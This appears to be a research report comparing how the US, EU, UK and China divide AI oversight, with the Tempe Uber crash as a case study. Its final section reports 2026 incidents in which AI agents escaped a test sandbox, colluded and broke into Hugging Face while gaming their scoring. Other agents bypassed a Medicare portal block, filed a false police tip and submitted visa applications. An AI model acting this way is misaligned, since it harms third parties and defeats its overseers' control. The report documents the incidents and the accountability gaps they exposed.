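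CAISSI has also had management problems. In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to its own staff, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* adds that the centre has an annual budget of $10 million and no permanent director, and has stopped publishing its assessments. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so its details need caution, but both accounts describe control moving towards the White House.

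### State laws

States have passed the binding AI rules that Congress has not. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

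New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting an incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois requires safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and California has created a process for validating AI auditors.

These laws regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, and many other state laws regulate how people use AI. Another Illinois law, House Bill 3773, which Kyrychenko and colleagues reviewed, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell applicants and staff when they use it in employment decisions. An Illinois university using the recruitment agent would have to follow this law, even if the agent's provider was too small for the rules on developers to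 apply.

### Federal attempts to override the states

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject, or authorise an agency to do so, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Congress has not passed any of the proposals to override state AI laws.

| Date | Attempt | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
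| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones | State laws stayed in force unless a court or legislature changed them |
| March 2026 | A White House framework asking Congress for a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard | No statute |
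| June 2026 | A House draft that would override state laws for three years | 203 state lawmakers opposed it, and a narrower bill followed |
| July 2026 | An FTC proposal to treat some state AI laws as already overridden | The FTC asked for public comments |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding certain duties for AI developers | One of its two authors is rewriting it |

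The White House framework would also avoid creating any new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, Kelley (2026) describes the June draft as a bipartisan proposal.

Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). He is right about the executive order, which can direct federal lawyers to sue a state but cannot decide the outcome. The FTC argues that federal regulation overrides a state law such as Colorado's where the two conflict. A court could accept that argument for a particular law, but an FTC policy statement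 would not bind the court.

Federal pressure may have limited state AI regulation, which federal law has not done. In February the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to House Bill 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

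Neither case proves that the pressure was decisive. Many state bills fail without any federal letter, and Colorado's legislators had postponed their law before the lawsuits. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

The FRONTIER Act now matters most. Its July text would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate the organisations that use AI. In November Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the Act, published an outline that would make it a federal floor, so state laws that protected people more would survive.

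If the final Act gave developers 15 days to report an incident, the July wording could void New York's 72-hour deadline, whereas a federal floor would keep it because it is stricter. Other rules would be harder to compare. If the federal law required an annual audit of a company's safety plan and a state required two narrower audits, somebody would have to decide which protected people more. Trahan has not yet released the full text.

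*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. She will probably have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Her party's 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes that most bills need there, and far from the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

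### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to four layers of control:

- controls on models during training and use, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
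- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026), but it is not legally binding. Its text suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The signatories will also meet to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise competition concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

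The companies have since accepted some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. The FTC could treat it as deception if a company falsely told the public that an auditor had checked its controls. But a promise only to "aim" for a review is hardly specific enough to break.

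Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency task force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others. The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do.

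The Force has less central authority than its name suggests. It can coordinate agencies, but it cannot license a model or penalise a developer. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the Force's charter directs it to review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, and to recommend better responses "under existing authorities".

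### The European Union: one law, many enforcers

The AI Act divides enforcement between the European Commission and the member states. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, test a model and require its developer to reduce a serious risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these developers, up to the same maximum that applies to most breaches of the high-risk duties.

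National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems built on those models. The name comes from product safety law, in which national inspectors check toys, machinery and other goods already on sale. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act copies this approach and that lawmakers added the separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations. This helps explain why two levels of government enforce the Act.

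Each EU country chooses its authorities within limits that the AI Act sets. Financial supervisors normally oversee high-risk AI in banks, for example, and data protection authorities oversee many police uses. Spain set up a dedicated AI agency, while Ireland named 15 existing authorities. A European AI Board, with a representative from each country, helps the authorities apply the Act consistently but cannot decide cases for them.

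The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 moved some of this work from national authorities to the AI Office in Brussels. The original Act already let the AI Office monitor a system if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The amendment made the AI Office the main enforcer for these systems and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee some of these systems, including AI in products that existing safety laws cover and AI used in policing, border control, courts and finance.

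Which authority supervises an AI agent can depend on who built the underlying model. If OpenAI sells an office agent that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both the model and the agent. If a small recruitment company builds an agent on the same model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the agent.

### The United Kingdom: cooperation without a central power

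The UK has no general AI law. In 2023 the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It considered legally requiring regulators to take account of these principles but decided not to at first, so a regulator that does little about AI breaks no AI-specific law.

Four regulators with an interest in digital markets coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: the Information Commissioner's Office, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority, and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety. The forum lets them publish joint advice, such as their October statement on agents, but it has no statutory powers and cannot settle disputes between them. The medicines regulator, which also oversees medical devices, is not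 a member.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, as CAISI does in the United States. Both depend on developers' cooperation and cannot stop a release.

### China, and the missing international regulator

China regulates AI more centrally, mainly through the Cyberspace Administration, which also supervises online content. In 2023 the Administration and six other government bodies issued rules for generative AI services. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Administration. No American or British authority has comparable power over chatbots in general.

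China has no single AI statute either. Kyrychenko and colleagues list five laws and sets of rules that affect AI there, covering cybersecurity, personal information, recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The 2023 generative AI rules exempt organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public, so a company's internal office agent would largely escape them. Much of the system exists to control public content, so strict rules for chatbots do not imply close supervision of agents.

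No international body can inspect an AI company or fine it. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and holds an intergovernmental dialogue, but neither makes binding rules. The United States has told its testing centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", in the words of NIST.

The AI Act partly fills this gap, because it applies to companies outside the EU that sell there and to systems whose output people use there. An American developer's model can therefore be under binding supervision by the EU but not by the US federal government.

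### Why do governments divide the work?

Most regulators are older than modern AI, and legislators set them up to address particular uses and harms. A faulty medical device can cause the same injury whether the fault is in its wiring or its software, so one authority can deal with both. A separate AI regulator would have to share such cases with the medical device regulator or take over part of its job.

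Some regulators oversee a technology across its different uses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees both power stations and medical uses of radioactive material, because the material is dangerous wherever it is. Some risks from advanced AI are similar. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous whatever its developer intended it for, which is a reason to supervise the model itself. A program that ranks job applicants, however, causes harm only through a particular use.

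Sectoral regulators know their own fields, but few have staff who can test an advanced model. It therefore makes sense to gather people with that skill in one place, as the EU, the UK and the United States have each done. Even there, testing methods are immature. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Head Topics, says earlier tests of agents checked only the final result, such as whether the agent had booked a flight, and missed errors along the way.

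Constitutions divide the work further. American states have a general power to protect their residents' health and safety, which they can use unless federal law stops them. In the EU, member states normally enforce common rules through their own authorities, and the Commission enforces them directly only where EU law allows. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, wants to divide the work by type of risk. States would keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

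Institutions also defend their powers. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders in the House lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

Governments and industry also disagree about what regulation costs. CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or nearly 94%, is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate is weak evidence for the size of the saving because that revenue depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much faster adoption raises productivity.

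CCIA's practical complaint about conflicting laws is stronger. Its president, Matt Schruers, points to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Such conflicts are hardest on small companies, which have fewer lawyers. Butler, his opponent on preemption, would also accept a national standard if it matched the strongest state protections. Much of the American argument about centralisation is about how strict the central rule would be.

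### How far is "no centralised framework" true?

Oversight of AI is least divided in the EU, which has one AI law for all its members. Enforcement there is still split among several authorities, although the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office a larger share of it.

In the United States, federal policy on advanced AI models consists of voluntary agreements, and the binding rules come from states. But federal law on medical devices and vehicle safety applies across the country, including to the AI in those products.

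The UK has no central framework specifically for AI, but its data protection law already applies across sectors to any organisation whose AI uses personal data. In China, one authority leads on public AI services, while other ministries and laws govern much of the rest. No single authority oversees AI internationally.

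## How does divided responsibility affect the oversight of one system?

Several authorities can each oversee part of an AI system while nobody oversees all of it. *The Future of Agentic AI*, published by the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in March 2026, describes a hypothetical large retailer whose AI assistant recommends products, applies discounts, books deliveries and handles refunds. The assistant can read customers' profiles and purchase histories, and it deals directly with payment companies, credit reference agencies and couriers.

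### One purchase, four regulators

Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant for a sofa that is out of stock. The assistant suggests a different one, applies a loyalty discount, offers store credit, checks her credit record, takes a deposit and books the delivery. She may experience all this as one step. The DRCF calls this the "bundling" of actions. Bundling makes it harder to tell what she agreed to and when.

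| Regulator | What it can examine | What it can require | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | The description of the sofa, the contract terms, refused refunds, and any collusion with rivals over prices | Clear information, fair terms, compensation for customers | Unfair or anti-competitive practices |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | The credit offer and any insurance sold with it | Good outcomes for customers, including protection from foreseeable harm | The retailer's credit and insurance business |
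| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | The use of her profile and credit record | An explanation, and a person to reconsider an automated refusal | Unlawful use of personal data |
| Ofcom | Searches of other websites, if they make the assistant a search service | Measures against illegal content and content harmful to children | Access to the service, through a court, in serious cases |

Ofcom's role is the least certain. The retailer built the assistant for its own catalogue, and Ofcom's duties would arise only if the assistant also searched other websites, for example to compare prices. Even then, it might not count as a search service, depending on the facts.

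None of the four has a general power to switch the assistant off. The FCA could stop it from offering credit, but the assistant could still sell sofas. The ICO comes closest, because the assistant uses personal data for most of its work and an order to stop using them would disable much of it. But the ICO could give that order only for a breach of data protection law. If the problem were misleading product descriptions, the CMA would have to act, and its order would concern the descriptions.

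The retailer can switch off the whole assistant at any time, and the supplier of the underlying model could cut off access. Businesses that earn money from the assistant therefore hold most of the power to halt it.

A problem spread thinly across several fields may be the hardest to stop. The assistant might slightly exaggerate the sofa's quality, collect slightly too much data and be slightly too willing to lend. Each regulator could reasonably decide that its share was too small to pursue, even though the customer now owes money for a sofa she would not otherwise have bought.

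### How oversight can weaken

The retailer is imaginary, so the example can show how divided oversight might fail but not how often it does.

Rules from different regulators can conflict. The FCA expects firms to identify vulnerable customers, which is easier if the assistant looks for missed payments or messages about losing a job. Data protection law lets the retailer use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The retailer can comply with both rules, but it has to decide how much searching is necessary, and one regulator might find that too little while the other finds it too much. The DRCF calls apparent tensions of this kind "regulatory friction" and expects regulators to identify and resolve them. It reports no case in which its members gave a company contradictory orders.

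Regulators may also disagree about what counts as adequate oversight. If the assistant refuses a customer credit, data protection law lets her have a person reconsider the decision. The FCA cares more about whether customers in general get good outcomes. A retailer that employs a careful reviewer for disputed refusals could satisfy the ICO while lending to hundreds of people who cannot repay, because customers do not usually dispute approvals. The four regulators have also not agreed on a definition of agentic AI.

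Evidence may reach an authority that can't make full use of it. Suppose the assistant learns which customers rarely complain, then refuses them refunds and offers them worse credit. The refunds would concern the CMA and the credit the FCA, while the ICO could demand the records that show how the assistant profiles people. Each authority might see only a few odd cases. They can share evidence, but somebody first has to suspect that the cases are connected.

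Enforcers also differ in technical skill. The CMA has built its own AI agents to detect drip pricing on shopping websites, in which a seller adds compulsory fees late in the purchase. Local trading standards officers also enforce consumer law, but few are likely to have such a tool. If the assistant added a fee for only some customers, an officer who made one test purchase could easily miss it. This effect is plausible but not documented.

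Responsibility is also divided among the companies that build and use the assistant. The DRCF calls this the "many hands problem". According to Reed and colleagues, the company using an AI system may not know its risks because a supplier keeps them confidential or is unaware of them, or because they arise only when several companies' products work together.

For example, the developer may know that the model tends to give in to insistent users. A second company builds the assistant and lets it issue vouchers, and the retailer sets a generous spending limit. Customers who argue then pay less than customers who don't, although none of the three companies chose that result.

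Reed and colleagues propose keeping the retailer primarily responsible but giving its suppliers duties that match their knowledge and control. Microsoft funded their research, but regulating suppliers more closely would do little to serve its interests.

Victims can sometimes get a remedy even when responsibility is divided. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling made it clear that the passenger could claim from the airline, and it did not require anyone to find out which company's work had caused the mistake.

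### The Tempe crash

A gap that no authority covers can do more damage than any of these problems. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no pedestrian crossing. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she kept looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

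The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the collision from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
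| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switches several times between "other" and "vehicle", then to "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and suspends braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Braking still suspended | Looks back at the road |
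| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as she takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit Herzberg.

Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing, even though Uber trained its operators to watch for them and operators encountered them regularly.

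Uber had suspended emergency braking for one second because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to act during that time but did not alert her when the second began. After that, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash, not if it could only make the crash less severe.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to choose between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre tested the same car model on a closed track, where it either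 avoided a dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

### What Uber had removed

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. This operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in roughly the last three minutes. The NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

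Uber had made her job harder the previous autumn. Until then, a second employee had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events. Uber installed a tablet that simplified the recording and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. She sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she picked up her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

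A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

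Uber changed much of this before it resumed testing in December 2018. It put two people in each car again, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. None of these changes required a technical advance comparable to a self-driving car, so a regulator could reasonably have asked for most of them before the crash.

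### Between Arizona and Washington

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said Uber's poor safety management and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's crossing where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. This division is difficult to apply to a test car that software drives and a person supervises. NHTSA had no safety standards for automated driving. Disabling Volvo's emergency braking broke no federal rule, because none required cars to have it. Developers could voluntarily send NHTSA an assessment of their own safety, but NHTSA did not evaluate them. By late 2019, 16 companies had sent one, while California alone had given testing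 permits to 62. The states therefore got little help from NHTSA in judging whether a company's tests were safe.

Arizona required even less than California. Its governor had issued new rules on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. Companies testing cars with nobody inside had to state in writing that the cars met federal standards and could stop safely if the system failed, but the state had no procedure for checking these statements. A company that kept an operator in the car didn't have to submit a statement, so Uber sent nothing. Arizona also did not check whether Uber's operator could do her job.

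Companies can also avoid stricter rules in one state by operating in another. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed them.

Eight days after Herzberg's death, the governor ordered the suspension of Uber's permission to test. Arizona could stop the tests, but it had no procedure for determining in advance whether it should. The NTSB recommended that the state require companies to explain, in an application to test, how they would deal with inattentive operators, and that it have experts assess each application. It also asked NHTSA to make the safety reports compulsory and evaluate them.

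These recommendations would fill the gap, but there is no proof that they would have saved Herzberg. Uber might have described its cameras in an application without admitting that nobody watched the recordings. A single national authority with no rules for test cars would have left the same gap. The investigation does establish that no authority assessed Uber's safety arrangements before the company tested on public roads, and that neither level of government had taken responsibility for doing so.

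### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even if she had little control over what happened. The operator then protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots lost control. Public accounts stressed the pilots' mistakes more than the role of the automation, which had left them with little practice and then left them to handle a confusing emergency.

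In Tempe, only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

This outcome fits Elish's description because only the operator was convicted. Others had decided to suspend the braking, to remove her colleague and not to review the recordings. If complacency is as predictable as the NTSB found, the managers who relied on her attention could have foreseen that it would lapse.

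But the operator had more control than the term suggests. An operator who was watching the road would have had time to brake, and her employer's rules and Arizona law barred her from watching a screen while driving. Blaming her was not a mistake in itself. She would have fit the term much better if she had been paying attention and the car had given her only one second's warning.

Uber also faced some consequences. It settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, closed its Arizona operation and faced severe public criticism from a federal agency. The case therefore supports a narrower version of Elish's claim, that the harshest personal penalty fell on the person with the least say in how the system worked. One prosecution cannot show how common this is.

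Divided oversight may have contributed to this result. Prosecutors could charge a careless driver with familiar offences under state law, but Uber's system had not violated any federal safety standard. However, the prosecutor's decision about Uber may simply have reflected the difficulty of proving that a company committed a crime.

### When overlap helps

Dividing the work among authorities can also improve oversight. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the American legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argue that Congress often gives several agencies overlapping or closely related duties, sometimes deliberately. Agencies contribute different expertise, and one may notice what another has missed. An industry also finds it harder to turn regulation to its own advantage if it has to win over several agencies.

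Freeman and Rossi accept that shared duties can waste effort and let each agency leave a problem to the others. Their main remedy is better coordination. Agencies can consult one another, sign agreements about who does what, or make rules jointly, and the White House can direct them to cooperate. In one of their examples, NHTSA sets fuel economy standards for cars and the Environmental Protection Agency regulates cars' greenhouse gas emissions, which depend largely on how much fuel they burn. In 2010 the two agencies jointly issued matching standards so that manufacturers could design one set of cars to satisfy both.

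A second authority helps only if it does its own checking. Suppose, to take invented figures, that one authority would detect 60% of serious breaches. Two equally good authorities working independently would detect 84%, because both would miss only 16%. If each relied on the other and its own detection rate fell to 30%, together they would detect 51%, which is less than the single authority would detect alone.

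The Tempe crash provides evidence for the first benefit. The NTSB had no part in approving Uber's tests or setting vehicle standards, and it publicly criticised both Arizona and NHTSA. An agency investigating its own decisions might have been less frank. But the NTSB's investigation came after a death, and it could only make recommendations. In its covering letter, the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to respond within 90 days. In 2021 NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving. This rule gives NHTSA information about failures but does not require anyone to assess a company's safety plan before testing starts.

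It is less certain that having several authorities makes capture harder. It does when a company must satisfy all of them, as the retailer must satisfy the CMA, the FCA and the ICO. But Uber could choose whether to test in California or Arizona, and a company with that choice needs only one welcoming authority.

The DRCF hopes to find "regulatory synergy" where its members' powers overlap. For example, if the sofa customer was refused credit because of wrong personal data, the ICO and the FCA could investigate together instead of asking the retailer for the same records twice. The forum already uses consultation and joint publications, the milder tools Freeman and Rossi describe. Its members could also agree which of them leads when an agent causes problems in several fields. That would settle who investigates the retail assistant, but only Parliament could give the lead regulator the power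 to halt the whole assistant.

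## Who detected the agent incidents of 2026, and who answered for them?

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their own agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Most of these agents were in training or under test, so no customer was supervising them. The two best-documented cases involve OpenAI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well its agents could hack by giving them exercises in an isolated environment. It switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the agents' full ability. Some agents got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

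OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and the research group Redwood to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received exercises that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, although they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that this was outside their task.

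Most of the following timeline comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

- Around 26 May: an internal team sees an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet when it should not.
- 27 June: a security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call team advises that the test need not stop.
- 5 July: after an internal service fails, staff discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuild the service, and testing resumes on 7 July.
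- 11 to 13 July: agents enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face cuts them off on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- 19 July: a new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. By 16 July, Hugging Face had contained it and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

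The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which was so much text that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They say some judgement calls in drafting were affected by concern that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

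OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, so the account of the warnings in May, June and early July rests mainly on OpenAI's word. The NTSB, by contrast, could investigate the crash in Tempe without Uber's invitation.

### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI assigned research on medical spending to an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked access to some information, the agent got around the block and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

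In November the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened, in Australian time:

- 19 June: the agent enters the portal.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
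- 11 September: staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: the agency confirms the weakness, rates the impact as low, informs the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public a few days later. OpenAI took up to 54 of the 92 days between the breach and 19 September to record the incident, and at least 29 more to send the email. The Australian government had the email for the last nine days.

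Nobody in Australia had noticed the breach. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' assigned work | Solve hacking exercises in an isolated test | Research medical spending |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, within about two days | OpenAI, within about eight weeks |
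| Time until OpenAI told the victim | Nine days | About 12 weeks |
| First recipient | Hugging Face | A public inbox for security tips |
| Duty to report | No general federal duty for AI incidents | No AI-specific duty |
| Official response | Federal Trade Commission and Senate inquiries | Taskforce, forensic investigation, parliamentary hearing |

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Between April and July, Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations because a misconfigured test had given them internet access, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive of the security company Mitiga, reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May and that Google took about four months to confirm it. The article counts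 Meta as the fourth developer to disclose unauthorised actions by agents in training or tests.

Some of these actions involved no break-in. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and Anthropic did not detect the tip for 72 days.

### What the authorities did

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

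The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, a legal standard that fits products on sale better than an unreleased model being tested. The agency would have a clearer case if a company had told customers that its safeguards were stronger than its own records showed. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the demands also cover some marketing materials, and that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the day before under consumer protection laws.

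In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Senators can use an inquiry to question executives and publish their findings, but they cannot fine a company.

The White House began to describe incident reporting as compulsory. Anthropic had told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. The department processed none of them. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, said his group had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). The Force also called reporting a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement specified no way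 to check compliance and no penalty.

Australia held a public hearing on 6 October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had since informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

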